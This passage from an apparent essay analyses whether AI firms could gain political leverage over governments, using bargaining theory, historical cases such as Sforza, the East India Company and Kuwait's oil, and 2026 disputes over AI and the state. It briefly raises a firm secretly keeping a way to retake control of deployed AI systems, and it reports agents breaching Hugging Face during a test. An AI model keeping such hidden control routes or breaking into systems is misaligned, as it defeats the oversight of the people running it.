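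Sweden fits their theory better than one about soldiers. It had stayed out of the First World War, but revolution had broken out in Russia and Germany, and Swedish workers were protesting for democracy. In November 1918 the Conservatives and the upper classes saw this as a revolutionary threat and conceded.

The model fits other evidence less well. In it, the elite gives the poor majority control of taxes in a single step, and a smaller reform would not reassure anyone. But the 1832 act created an electorate of only 813,000 and left about 23 million people without a vote. Acemoglu and Robinson say that adding a middle class to the model could allow for gradual reforms, and they admit that the evidence from the United States is more mixed. They also accept that changing social values explain votes for women better than fear of revolution does. Their evidence comes from a close study of four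 countries, and the threat of revolt often coincided with other pressures.

### When repression becomes cheap

The elite in this model cannot fight back, so it can only pay the poor, extend the vote or lose everything. But the model still shows what happens when revolt becomes less rewarding. If a revolution in the example destroyed 60 per cent of the economy, each poor person would get 50 a year afterwards, the same as under the existing government. The poor would then have no reason to revolt, so the rich would have no reason to offer them anything.

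In a companion paper, *Democratization or Repression?* (1999), Acemoglu and Robinson model an elite that can use force. They argue that small concessions can look like weakness and encourage people to demand more, so the elite may have to choose between repression and full democracy.

Extending the earlier example shows how that choice depends on cost. Suppose repression always works, but each rich person has to pay for it every time revolt threatens. Democracy would cost that person 60 a year forever, which is worth 600 today. If revolt threatens one year in ten, repression is cheaper than democracy as long as it costs less than about 316 each time, a little more than a rich person's yearly income. If revolt threatens three years in four, each rich person would otherwise pay the poor about 52 in each of those years to keep the peace, so repression has to cost less than that. At a cost of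 20, repression is cheaper in both cases, and the poor get neither the vote nor the payments.

Repression has often been difficult because it needs many people, who may refuse to take part. In Petrograd in February 1917, soldiers ordered to fire on demonstrators joined them instead, and the tsar abdicated within days. AI could make repression easier. Surveillance could help a small police force find organisers before a protest grows, and autonomous weapons could replace some of the soldiers who might refuse. Both would weaken the public's threat of revolt. Who would gain from this depends on who can direct the systems.

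### Makers, owners and operators

For bargaining purposes, the holder of a coercive asset is whoever can withhold it from the ruler or use it against him. This may not be its maker or legal owner. Suppose a company makes a rifle, the state buys it, and a soldier carries it. The company can refuse to sell more rifles, but this matters only if the state can't buy them elsewhere. The state can order the soldier to fire, but the soldier can refuse on the spot or aim at someone else. If enough soldiers do so, legal ownership gives the state little control over the rifles.

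A government that pays for force someone else commands can lose power to that commander, as Milan's republic did to the mercenary captain Francesco Sforza. The duke of Milan died in 1447 without a legitimate son, and the citizens set up a republic. They hired Sforza to defend it against Venice. He was married to the late duke's daughter and wanted the duchy. In 1448 he defeated the Venetians at Caravaggio, made a deal with them and marched on Milan. He cut off the city's food, and early in 1450 the citizens let him in and accepted him as duke.

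Sforza's advantage was that the troops followed him, although he had not made their weapons and Milan had supplied much of the money. He was also lucky that the republic was divided and hungry, and that his marriage gave him a claim most captains lacked. Even so, Milan had no troops of its own strong enough to stop him. A supplier of force who also commands it may be able to take over the government rather than just influence it.

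The English East India Company, a trading firm with a royal charter, also had an army. In the eighteenth century its troops conquered large parts of India, and in 1765 it gained the right to collect the taxes of Bengal. It had political voice at home as well. Shareholders and former employees sat in Parliament, and the Company helped defeat a 1783 bill that would have put its affairs under parliamentary commissioners.

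Parliament brought the Company under control anyway. When the Company ran short of money in 1772 and asked for a loan, the government used the opportunity to impose some supervision the next year. An act of 1784 created a board of ministers with power over the Company's political and military decisions. Later acts ended its trading monopolies. In 1857 much of its Bengal army mutinied, and British forces and other Indian troops fought for more than a year to put down the rebellion. Parliament transferred the Company's territories and army to the crown in 1858.

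The Company could not do what Sforza had done. Its army was months away by sea, while its directors lived in London, within reach of the law. Its right to trade and govern depended on a charter that Parliament could change, and it sometimes needed Parliament's money and the crown's troops. The mutiny then showed that the directors did not fully command the army they owned, because its Indian soldiers could turn on them.

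In India, the East India Company ruled people who had no say in how it used its power. So a firm with an army can be weak in its home country and still dominate people elsewhere. British control over the Company changed which people in Britain ruled Indians, but did not give Indians a political voice.

The maker of an AI system is the firm that trains the model. That firm may also own the model and run it on its own computers, or it may deliver a copy for the government to run. The operators are the people who can give the system orders, change it or switch it off. A force of obedient AI systems could have very few operators, compared with the thousands in a human army.

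A firm that ran the systems itself could cut off service during an operation. If the government had its own copy and could maintain it, the firm could withhold only repairs and new versions. The firm would be in a stronger position than in either case, and much closer to Sforza's, if it had secretly kept a way to take back control.

### Facial recognition in China

China's facial-recognition industry is an early case of firms supplying a government with AI for domestic control. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja and colleagues combined records of local unrest with data on facial-recognition firms and their contracts with Chinese authorities. Local governments bought more of the technology after unrest, particularly for the police. Because people are more likely to protest in good weather, the researchers used the weather to test whether the technology reduced unrest. In places that had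 already bought more of the technology, good weather led to less unrest than it did elsewhere.

The contracts also benefited the firms, which went on to produce more new software for government and commercial customers and became more likely to export. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), a related paper by the same group, found that autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to buy facial-recognition technology from China, and more so in years of domestic unrest.

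This is good evidence that AI can make a government less vulnerable to protest. It also shows that a firm can get rich from supplying that technology without controlling how the government uses it. The police choose whom to watch, and they control much of the data that the firms want. The studies do not measure political voice, so some of these firms may have gained influence over industrial policy or procurement. But nothing in the findings suggests that the authorities had to give them a say in government to deploy the cameras.

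### Anthropic and the US defence department

A dispute in early 2026 tested what happens when an AI firm in a democracy tries to restrict the use of its systems. In July 2025, the US defence department had given Anthropic, the developer of Claude, a contract worth up to 200 million dollars. Anthropic's terms ruled out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted to be able to use Claude for any lawful purpose and argued that a supplier should not decide what the military may do.

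The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic until 27 February 2026 to agree. The department threatened to label the firm a risk to its supply chain, or to use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private companies for national defence. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said publicly the day before the deadline that the company would not drop the two limits. On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave the defence department and some others up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation, which was meant to keep military contractors from using Claude in their work for the department.

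The same day, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply models for the department's classified networks. It said the deal also protected against domestic mass surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons, though the contract allowed use for all lawful purposes.

Anthropic sued in March, and later that month a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the president's order and the designation, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation for the company's public stance. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend another designation, made under a different law, while it considered the case. So the courts had given Anthropic some protection, but the department did not have to accept its terms.

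Anthropic refused to supply the military on the department's terms, but the department had another supplier ready. Anthropic was therefore like a citizen in Clark and colleagues' game who can leave but whom the government can do without. The department wanted a phase-out of up to six months, which suggests that replacing Claude was inconvenient, and the threat to compel the firm suggests that some officials valued its technology. The department still did not give way by the deadline.

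One dispute with one administration cannot show how much leverage AI suppliers will have in general. The outcome might have been different if every capable firm had insisted on the same limits, or if the department had been in the middle of a war it could not fight without Claude. The dispute does show that a government can punish a supplier for withholding a coercive asset, and that the supplier may then depend more on courts than on customers for protection. A firm that wants to limit how the military uses its AI has to do so before the government can replace the firm or run the system without its help.

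Bargaining theory therefore predicts an advantage in matters of force for whoever commands it. AI executives could have that advantage if they ran the systems an army depended on and no government could take over or switch suppliers. In a state with effective control of its armed forces, presidents, ministers and generals are more likely to have it. Which group gives the orders may make little difference to the public, because neither would need large numbers of citizens to carry them out.

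## Whether AI owners can withhold what states need

The case that AI owners will gain political voice because governments need their money has four premises:

1. AI profits come to supply a large share of government revenue.
2. Owners can withhold that revenue by moving profits, hiding them or investing less.
3. The government cannot cheaply seize the AI systems or replace owners who refuse to cooperate.
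4. Owners can act together, so the government cannot play them off against each other.

If all four are true, governments will have to give AI owners more of what they want. In the United States, home to most of the leading AI firms, the government does not yet depend on AI profits, and owners have only a limited ability to withhold those profits or to act together. But owners can influence even a government that doesn't need their taxes, and observers can easily mistake that influence for a fiscal bargain.

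### Where tax revenue comes from

About three quarters of US federal tax revenue comes from labour, according to Korinek and Lockwood's *The future of tax policy* (2026). Payroll taxes bring in about 36 per cent of revenue and individual income tax about 49 per cent. Around a fifth of that income tax falls on business and investment income, and most of the rest falls on wages and pensions. All other federal taxes, including corporate tax, make up the remaining 15 per cent. So even if AI firms paid all of the country's corporate tax, the federal government would still depend far more on people's wages.

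This could change if AI replaced workers. The two economists work out which taxes would remain useful in a longer technical paper, Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*. (Korinek has an unpaid seat on an advisory council at Anthropic, which had no say in the analysis.) They assume machines that can do essentially all economically valuable work:

| | Taxes on labour | Taxes on consumption | Taxes on capital income |
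|---|---|---|---|
| **Today** | Main source | Supporting | Supporting |
| **AI does most of the work, but people still do most of the consuming** | Irrelevant | Main source | Supporting |
| **AI systems also absorb a growing share of resources** | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Main source |

Revenue from labour taxes falls first because a tax on wages can't raise more than the wages themselves. A 30 per cent tax on wages raises 18 per cent of national income when wages are 60 per cent of that income, but only 1.5 per cent if wages fall to 5 per cent.

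Consumption taxes would then raise most of the revenue. Korinek and Lockwood prefer them to taxes on ordinary investment returns because taxing those returns discourages investment. They suggest taxing AI services that consumers buy, such as chatbots or robot cleaners, but not AI that businesses use in production.

That choice would also affect the owners' leverage. An AI firm can move its headquarters without moving its customers, so it could escape a tax on sales only by giving up the sales. But in an economy almost without wages, many customers would be spending money from the government, so most of the net revenue would have to come from people with other income, mainly owners of capital. They could avoid the tax by living and spending somewhere else. The government would worry less about where firms booked their profits and more about where rich people lived.

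If AI systems eventually reinvested most of what they earned, human spending would be too small to tax, so the government would have to tax AI capital directly. Korinek and Lockwood compare this tax to harvesting, because taking more now leaves less to grow. In their simplest model, people who value next year's consumption at 96 per cent of this year's should take 4 per cent of the AI capital each year. If people are less willing to wait for their share and the capital grows by 20 per cent a year, the best rate is about 11 per cent.

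These are the rates a government should choose if everyone obeys it, but bargaining theorists doubt that it can count on obedience. An owner with enough leverage could refuse to pay the 4 per cent, or pay it only in exchange for something else.

### Profits that pay no tax

AI firms can earn large profits and pay little tax on them. The US corporate tax lets firms deduct interest and the falling value of their equipment. As Korinek and Lockwood explain, these deductions roughly exempt the "normal" return on capital, the minimum that makes an investment worthwhile. The tax therefore falls mainly on rents, the returns above that minimum. When firms borrow to buy equipment and can deduct its cost faster than it loses value, the tax can become a subsidy.

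Since 2025, US law has again let firms deduct the full cost of most equipment in the year they buy it. A firm that made $10 billion and spent it all on chips might owe no federal income tax that year. Korinek and Lockwood describe a hypothetical future in which AI systems run companies by themselves, reinvest most of the surplus and generate very little tax revenue.

Untaxed profits give a firm's owner no leverage in a fiscal bargain, because the government would lose no profits tax if the firm left. This is true even if the firm could leave easily. A government could therefore depend very little on AI firms for money, even in an economy full of very profitable ones.

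Low taxes can themselves be a sign of influence, though. A firm can use its leverage before it has any tax to withhold. While choosing a site for a data centre, it can ask several US states for offers, and many respond with tax exemptions. Good Jobs First, which monitors business subsidies, found in *Cloudy with a Loss of Spending Control* (2025) that at least ten states were each losing more than 100 million dollars a year to such exemptions.

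This makes tax payments a poor measure of political voice. A firm may pay little because it bargained for a lower tax bill, or because the government wrote a general rule to encourage investment without that firm in mind. It would be more useful to know whether the firm had a credible alternative site and whether similar firms without one pay more.

A firm's taxes may also be low because it has a powerful government at home. In June 2025 Canada was about to collect a digital services tax, mostly from large US technology companies. President Trump broke off trade talks over it, and Canada cancelled the tax just before the first payments were due. The companies benefited, but Canada mainly feared losing access to the American market, which the companies could not have withheld.

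### What owners can move

Albert Hirschman, whose scheme Clark and colleagues turned into a game, argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that the chance to leave ("exit") can discourage people from complaining. He started from the Nigerian railways, which stayed bad despite competition from trucks. The customers who cared most about good service had switched to trucks, so the railways lost the people most likely to demand improvements.

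Hirschman later applied the idea to capital in *Exit, Voice, and the State* (1978). He drew on eighteenth-century writers such as Montesquieu, who thought movable wealth would restrain rulers because its owners could move it beyond the rulers' reach. AI owners who could leave easily might win low taxes, but like Silve's Latin American investors, they would have little reason to improve the government for everyone else.

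An AI company consists of several assets, and some are much easier to move than others:

| Asset | How easily owners can move it | What holds it back |
|---|---|---|
| **Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model** | In hours, as a copy | They are useless without chips to run them, and a government can forbid the transfer |
| **Intellectual property and booked profits** | On paper, to a subsidiary abroad | Minimum taxes and rules on dealings between subsidiaries |
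| **Skilled staff** | One by one, over months | Visas, families and job offers from rivals |
| **Chips** | By air or sea | Export controls, and the need for a powered building at the other end |
| **Data centres and their power supply** | Not at all | Building a replacement can take years |

In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), the economist Raymond Vernon described an "obsolescing bargain" between governments and foreign investors, seen most clearly in mining and oil. A government that wanted a mine had to offer good terms, because the company could dig elsewhere. Once the company had spent its money on a mine it couldn't move, the government could raise taxes or demand a share of the business, and the company usually stayed.

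A data centre is in a similar position. Suppose one costs 10 billion dollars to build and earns 2 billion a year before tax, while the same money would earn 1 billion a year elsewhere. Before construction, the government can take at most 1 billion a year without losing the project. Once the data centre is built, the firm could perhaps sell its equipment for 3 billion and earn 300 million a year with the proceeds. The government can now take up to 1.7 billion a year before the firm would be better off closing.

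But the chips inside will be out of date within several years, and the firm must then decide whether to buy new ones. It probably won't if it expects to lose 1.7 billion a year. AI owners therefore keep more leverage than the owners of a mine that can run for decades on old equipment. Vernon likewise thought companies kept their bargaining power longer when host countries needed a steady supply of their new technology.

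In the earlier example, owners could withdraw 40 per cent of their tax after automation, which put 32 of the government's 100 at risk. Suppose instead that most of their profits come from data centres that can't move, and that tax rules reach most of the rest. They might then be able to withdraw only 5 per cent:

| After automation | Tax paid | Share they can withdraw | Tax at risk | Weight in policy |
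|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Workers** | 20 | 10% | 2 | 33% |
| **Owners** | 80 | 5% | 4 | 67% |

Owners still have more weight than workers, but their share is 67 per cent instead of 94. The government would collect 98 if it sided entirely with owners, 96 if it sided entirely with workers, and 98.7 under the best compromise. A government that also cared about something besides money, such as votes, could therefore disappoint the owners and lose little revenue. If the owners had also bargained their tax down to 10, they would put only 0.5 of revenue at risk, and workers would have four times the owners' weight.

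The United States is probably closer to 5 per cent than to 40. It taxes its citizens wherever they live, puts a minimum tax on many of its companies' foreign profits, and restricts exports of the most advanced chips. Owners have other options when dealing with small countries that host a single data centre or buy all their AI from abroad. But these countries collect little tax from AI firms, so losing the firms' services would hurt them more than losing the revenue.

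### Investment as leverage

The political scientist Charles Lindblom thought that business could get its way without paying much tax or making any threats. In *Politics and Markets* (1977) he pointed out that market societies leave most decisions about jobs and investment to private firms. A government can forbid a firm to do something but can't easily order it to invest. If firms invest less, people lose their jobs and blame the government, so officials try to keep firms willing to invest. In *The Market as Prison* (1982) he added that firms can punish a government without meaning to, because each one drops the projects that a new tax or regulation makes no longer worthwhile.

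If Lindblom is right, AI owners could gain political voice without supplying much revenue or acting together. A government might try to please an untaxed AI firm because it wanted growth from new data centres, or feared that a fall in AI share prices would hurt pensions.

Adam Przeworski and Michael Wallerstein agreed in *Structural Dependence of the State on Capital* (1988) that governments depend on private investment. But they showed with a formal model that a tax need not reduce investment if it falls on the profits that owners take out to spend and exempts what they reinvest.

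Suppose the government takes 40 per cent of any money that owners withdraw to spend. An owner who withdraws 100 today keeps 60. If she instead invests the 100 for a year at 10 per cent and then withdraws 110, she keeps 66. She gains 10 per cent by waiting, as she would without the tax, so she has the same reason to invest. The government can therefore tax owners' spending heavily without discouraging them from investing.

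The exception is the period before the tax starts. An owner who pays no tax today but expects one next year can keep 100 now or 66 later, so she will take the money out now. Owners are therefore most powerful while a government is still debating a reform, and a government that gets through this period loses much less afterwards.

Korinek and Lockwood's case for consumption taxes rests on similar reasoning. But the argument fails if owners can move their money to a country with lower taxes. At a foreign rate of 20 per cent, the owner in the example would keep 88 of her 110. Governments can limit this by agreeing on minimum taxes or by taxing their citizens' income wherever it is earned.

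Lindblom's own argument may also apply less well to AI. Voters punish governments for lost jobs, but a finished data centre employs few people, and many voters expect AI to destroy jobs. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that US voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November 2026. For officials in those places, welcoming the investment was a greater political risk than losing it.

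### Taking wealth or finding another supplier

Governments can take some of the wealth owners have already built up. In theory, an unexpected tax on existing capital does less damage than a yearly tax on its returns, because owners can't undo investments they have already made. But Korinek and Lockwood call such a tax impractical because investors would expect the government to repeat it.

In November 2026, California voters considered something close to this, a one-off tax of 5 per cent on the wealth of billionaires who lived in the state at the start of that year. Shortly before the year began, Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, moved several of the companies that manage their investments out of California. The day after the election, the measure was behind in the count, according to *‘This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics'* (Gioino, 2026). Some voters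 may have worried that other rich taxpayers would leave too. But wealthy opponents also paid for a campaign against the tax, so the vote doesn't show how much the threat of leaving mattered.

A government could go further and nationalise an AI firm. It could seize the buildings and copy the model, but it would still need engineers willing to work for it.

A government can often use another supplier, as the US defence department did when Anthropic refused its terms. Competition also limits how much tax revenue a government loses when one firm leaves. Suppose four AI firms each pay 20 in tax. If one leaves and its rivals pick up three quarters of its taxable business, the government loses only 5, compared with 80 if all four leave together.

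### Acting together

A joint threat would therefore be worth far more to AI firms than separate ones, but US competition law makes it risky. In 1983 about a hundred lawyers in Washington, D.C., who defended poor people at public expense, agreed to take no new cases until the city raised their fees. The city gave in within two weeks. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled that the boycott was illegal price-fixing. AI firms can legally lobby the government together, but they could face the same charge if they jointly refused to serve it until it improved their terms.

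AI owners also want different policies. Leading the Future, the largest AI campaign network, favours light regulation and a single national rulebook that would override state laws. Its donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave 25 million dollars each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, a rival network with significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive gave Public First 1 million dollars. The company gave millions to a related nonprofit on condition that none of the money went to elections.

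Firms that disagree about safety rules may still agree about taxes, electricity or planning permission. In Lindblom's account, they don't need to coordinate, because each firm responds to higher costs on its own. Competition weakens one firm's threat to stop serving the government more than it weakens the influence of an industry whose members all prefer to build where taxes are low.

### Lobbying and elections

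Unlike the tax revenue in a fiscal bargain, campaign money pays for advertisements rather than public services, and a politician who refuses to cooperate risks losing an election rather than revenue. A firm can use campaign money even if it pays no tax, can't move and has many competitors. For example, the cryptocurrency industry supplies very little federal revenue, yet *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026) reports that the industry's campaign groups spent $170.5 million on the 2026 congressional elections, more than twice as much as the AI groups did.

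AI firms and their leaders have also given more than $180 million to industry-affiliated campaign groups before the midterms, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). Much of this went to super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. White found that AI super PACs had spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats by election day. About $50 million helped Democrats and $29 million helped Republicans.

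The two main networks spent much of their money against each other. Sledge counts $50.7 million in primaries, including $21.3 million on one candidate, Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's law on the safety of frontier models. Stan gives slightly higher figures for that race. The table also draws on White (2026), *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*.

| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
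| **New York's 12th district, Democratic primary** | Over $8.1 million against Bores from Leading the Future, and about $15 million for him from Public First | Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety |
| **South Carolina Senate** | $4.1 million to $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican | Graham lost |
| **Michigan Senate** | Just over $1 million for Mike Rogers, a Republican, from a conservative AI group | Rogers lost |
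| **Maine Senate** | $810,000 for Susan Collins, the Republican incumbent, from the same group | Collins lost |
| **Colorado's 8th district** | $600,000 against Gabe Evans, the Republican incumbent, from Public First | Evans lost |

Graham's opponent had called her "Data Center Darline". The industry seems to have noticed how unpopular it was. Sledge found in late October that only 5 per cent of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The groups also tailored their advertisements to the politics of each district. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) describes one that praised a Democrat in Utah for having "fought back against MAGA" and another that called a Republican in Texas a "MAGA warrior". In October OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

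The money may still have bought something despite these defeats. Republicans did badly in general, and AI groups backed many of the Republicans who lost. The groups also gave to candidates who were almost certain to win. White thinks AI and crypto groups do this to buy or reward loyalty and to improve their record of backing winners. If so, the return on that money will show up in how members of Congress vote over the next two years.

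Lobbying has grown as well. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about 7.5 million dollars on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61 per cent more than a year earlier. Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026) reports that Meta alone spent 5.9 million dollars in the same quarter. The increase came as criticism of AI was growing in both parties, and it may partly mean that AI firms no longer expect to get their way without lobbying.

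### What governments have done

The federal government has mostly resisted regulating AI. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. On 29 September 2026, after a series of serious AI safety failures, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord at the White House. The accord calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight but leaves the companies to police themselves (Basu 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. The accord also mentions possible future laws, and Anthropic's chief executive described it as only a start.

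Congress and the states have been less accommodating. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposal from a budget bill that would have blocked state AI laws for up to ten years. Members of the current Congress have introduced at least 99 bills related to AI, and about half aim to reduce harms, according to figures cited by POGO. The most drastic is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent systems and pause advanced AI development, according to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) in the magazine Reason. Democrats won control of Congress that November (Chow 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*), but few of these bills are likely to become law if the president opposes them.

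California, which collects a lot of tax from the technology industry, sued OpenAI on 16 November. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test in July. The state alleges that inadequate safeguards made the attack foreseeable (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). If fear of losing tax revenue were decisive, California would have had more reason than most states to leave the company alone. But a lawsuit is far from a final judgment, and the state may doubt that OpenAI would leave over it.

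The contrast between Washington and California is hard to explain by tax revenue. Basu describes a president who increasingly sees American dominance in AI as central to his legacy, which is a reason to help AI firms whether or not they pay much tax. If governments were bargaining for revenue, they would make the largest concessions to the owners who could withdraw the most tax, and fewer concessions once those owners had built data centres they could not move. The competition among states to attract data centres fits the first prediction, but most federal revenue still comes from people's work.

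## When the ruler holds the asset and nobody else gains

A government that built its own AI systems or seized private ones would not need to bargain with AI owners, and it would need much less revenue from taxes on wages. It could also leave the systems in private hands but control the owners so tightly that they could not refuse an order. Either way, owners and citizens would lose leverage to the people who run the state.

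### States that live on rent

Several oil-producing countries have been in a similar position. Political scientists call them rentier states because their governments get most of their revenue from rent, meaning money that foreigners pay for a natural resource. The economist Hossein Mahdavy used the term for Iran in 1970. Oil takes few workers to produce and most of the buyers live abroad, so a government can collect a great deal of money without taxing its own people. *Critical Perspectives on the Evolution of a Rentier Constitutional State* (Al-Nafisi, 2012) summarises the usual version of the theory, in which the state then gives some of the money to the population to win its acceptance.

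Taxpayers lose leverage over a ruler when he gains income that doesn't depend on them. In a hypothetical case, a ruler's only income is 100 a year from merchants, who can withdraw 40 of it by leaving. Angering them puts 40 per cent of his income at risk. If oil brings in another 900, they can still withdraw 40, but that is only 4 per cent of his income.

Researchers disagree about how far this pattern holds. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross studied 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over much longer periods, in some cases from 1800, and found that growing reliance on oil or minerals did not generally make a country more authoritarian. Jørgen Andersen and Ross (2014) replied that oil did start to hinder democracy in the 1970s, when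 governments took over profits that had previously gone to foreign companies. If they are right, oil's effect on democracy depends mainly on who collects the profits.

### Kuwait's merchants before and after oil

Kuwait's merchants had unusual political power before oil. In the eighteenth century the leading families chose one family among them, the Al Sabah, to govern the town. According to Nosova's doctoral thesis on their history, the merchants paid for the ruler's government through customs dues, taxes and loans, and he consulted them on major decisions, including war. A Dutch East India Company official described the arrangement in 1756 as "an oligarchy of heads of families".

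The merchants could also leave. Much of their wealth came from pearls, and a merchant could sail to another port and take many of the divers with him. Sheikh Mubarak, who ruled from 1896 to 1915, raised customs duties several times between 1905 and 1908. In 1909 three prominent traders and pearl brokers left for Qatar and Bahrain in protest. Mubarak cancelled the new taxes and wrote to the three men himself to invite them back. The episode illustrates Bates and Lien's argument well, although Mubarak had risked the quarrel partly because an 1899 treaty with Britain had given him a protector and some money of his own.

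When the ruler died in 1921, the merchants formed a council and asked the ruling family to let it take part in decisions. The new ruler, Sheikh Ahmad, agreed but largely ignored the council, which dissolved after two months. In the following years the merchants had less and less to withhold, because Japanese cultured pearls ruined the pearl trade, Saudi Arabia imposed a trade embargo and the Depression made everything worse. Meanwhile, Sheikh Ahmad signed an oil concession in 1934 and kept up to 80 per cent of the payments for himself.

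In 1938 Kuwait's leading families elected a legislative assembly. *The Balancing Powers in Kuwait in the 1938 Majlis Movement* (Alebrahim 2021) puts the electorate at 320 people, or 150 by a British official's count. The assembly passed reforms to the courts, public finance and schools, and then tried to take control of the oil revenue. According to Qatar Digital Library's *Kuwait's Majlis Movement*, Britain had advised the ruler to accept a council, but supported him again because it feared for its oil concession. He dissolved the assembly after six months and got rid of its successor in March 1939.

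Kuwait began producing oil commercially in 1946. In 1951 a new ruler, Abdullah al-Salim, negotiated a half share of the oil profits, and the state's oil revenue rose from 7.5 million dinars that year to almost 35 million the next. Crystal (1990), in *Oil and Politics in the Gulf*, argues that this money ended the rulers' dependence on the merchants, who gave up their claim to formal political influence in "a trade of power for wealth". Crystal describes the rulers turning instead to their own relatives and to the wider population, who got jobs and public services.

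The wealth reached the merchants in several ways. The state bought land at inflated prices, and Nosova reports that merchants made up about 15 per cent of the beneficiaries in 1953 and 79 per cent in 1961. A 1960 law required foreign companies to work through a Kuwaiti agent, or a partner who owned at least 51 per cent of the business. Silve suggests that such rules work like a hidden tax on foreign investors. In Kuwait, local merchants collected much of it. The ruler also gave his relatives generous allowances so that they would stay out of business.

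Qatar had also depended on pearls, but its merchants were fewer and weaker than Kuwait's. Crystal finds that after oil exports began in 1949, Qatar's ruler dominated them far more thoroughly than Kuwait's ruler dominated his own merchants.

The simple prediction that political voice moves to rich owners has trouble explaining Kuwait. Its merchants lost leverage even as they became much richer, because the state no longer depended on their money. AI owners could likewise become enormously rich and lose influence if the government had income that did not depend on them.

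But Crystal's account oversimplifies in places. The ruler defeated the merchants' assembly about seven years before Kuwait produced oil commercially, so British support must explain part of his victory. The assembly also had a narrow base. Alebrahim criticises histories that reduce the conflict to sheikhs and merchants, and shows that villagers and other groups outside both camps, some of whom backed the ruler, affected the outcome.

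Nosova also disputes that the merchants withdrew from politics. In the 1950s many of them supported Arab nationalists who called for an elected assembly. When Kuwait became independent in 1961, Iraq claimed it as a province. The ruler needed support at home and recognition from other Arab states, which oil money could not fully buy, and he called elections. Merchant families supplied almost half of the 20 members of the body that drafted the constitution. In 1965 the new parliament refused to ratify the government's royalty agreement with the oil companies.

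So Kuwait's merchants kept bargaining with the ruler after oil, but oil changed what they bargained over. In 1909 they had threatened to take their money away from the ruler, whereas later they used parliament to get more of his money. In 1989, when the ruler had shut parliament down, they helped lead a movement for democracy. But they mostly sided with the government in the protests that began in 2011, when rival groups in parliament threatened their privileges.

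### The companies that owned the wells

Foreign oil companies resembled today's AI owners more closely than Kuwait's merchants did. They owned the operations that produced the money, and for decades they also had the expertise to run them, as well as the ships and customers needed to sell the oil. They worked under concessions, contracts that gave a company the sole right to look for oil in a large area and sell what it found.

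The early terms were generous to the companies. In 1901 the shah of Persia gave William Knox D'Arcy, a British investor, rights over most of the country for 60 years in return for £20,000 in cash, the same amount in shares and 16 per cent of the profits. Kuwait's 1934 concession covered the entire country for 75 years.

The companies had no armies and relied on their home governments for force, which could work well, as in Iran. Iran nationalised its British-owned oil industry in 1951, and the British company withdrew its staff and threatened to sue anyone who bought the oil. Other large companies joined the boycott and pumped more in Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and Iraq, and Iran's exports almost stopped. In 1953 American and British intelligence services helped to overthrow the prime minister, Mohammad Mossadegh, and a group of foreign companies took over production the following year. Even then,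 Iran kept formal ownership of the oil and got half the profits.

By the 1970s the companies had lost most of these advantages. Britain withdrew its forces from the Gulf in 1971. The world was using so much oil that companies could no longer easily replace what one country produced, and some of the newer firms had nowhere else to go. In 1970 Libya ordered Occidental, an American company that depended heavily on Libyan oil, to cut production until it agreed to pay more. Producing countries had also trained more of their own engineers and had begun to coordinate through OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation. Vernon's obsolescing bargain ended in outright takeover:

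| Country | What the government took |
|---|---|
| **Algeria** | 51 per cent of French oil companies' operations in 1971 |
| **Libya** | BP's operations in 1971, and at least half of most other companies' in 1973 |
| **Iraq** | The Iraq Petroleum Company's main fields in 1972 |
| **Kuwait** | 60 per cent of the Kuwait Oil Company in 1974 and the rest in 1975 |
| **Qatar** | 60 per cent of the main operations in 1974 and the rest by 1977 |
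| **Venezuela** | The whole industry in 1976 |
| **Saudi Arabia** | 25 per cent of Aramco in 1973, 60 per cent in 1974 and all of it by 1980 |

Many of the companies stayed on as buyers and contractors. They still had tankers, refineries and technical skills, and governments paid for these. But they could no longer decide how much oil a country produced or what price it sold for.

Kuwaiti citizens did not gain the political voice that the companies lost. The ruler suspended parliament in 1976, the year after the state took full ownership of the oil company. He had other motives, including fear that Lebanon's civil war would spread unrest, so the timing is weak evidence that state ownership led to the suspension. But it fits Andersen and Ross's view that oil began to hinder democracy once governments collected the profits.

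### China's technology firms

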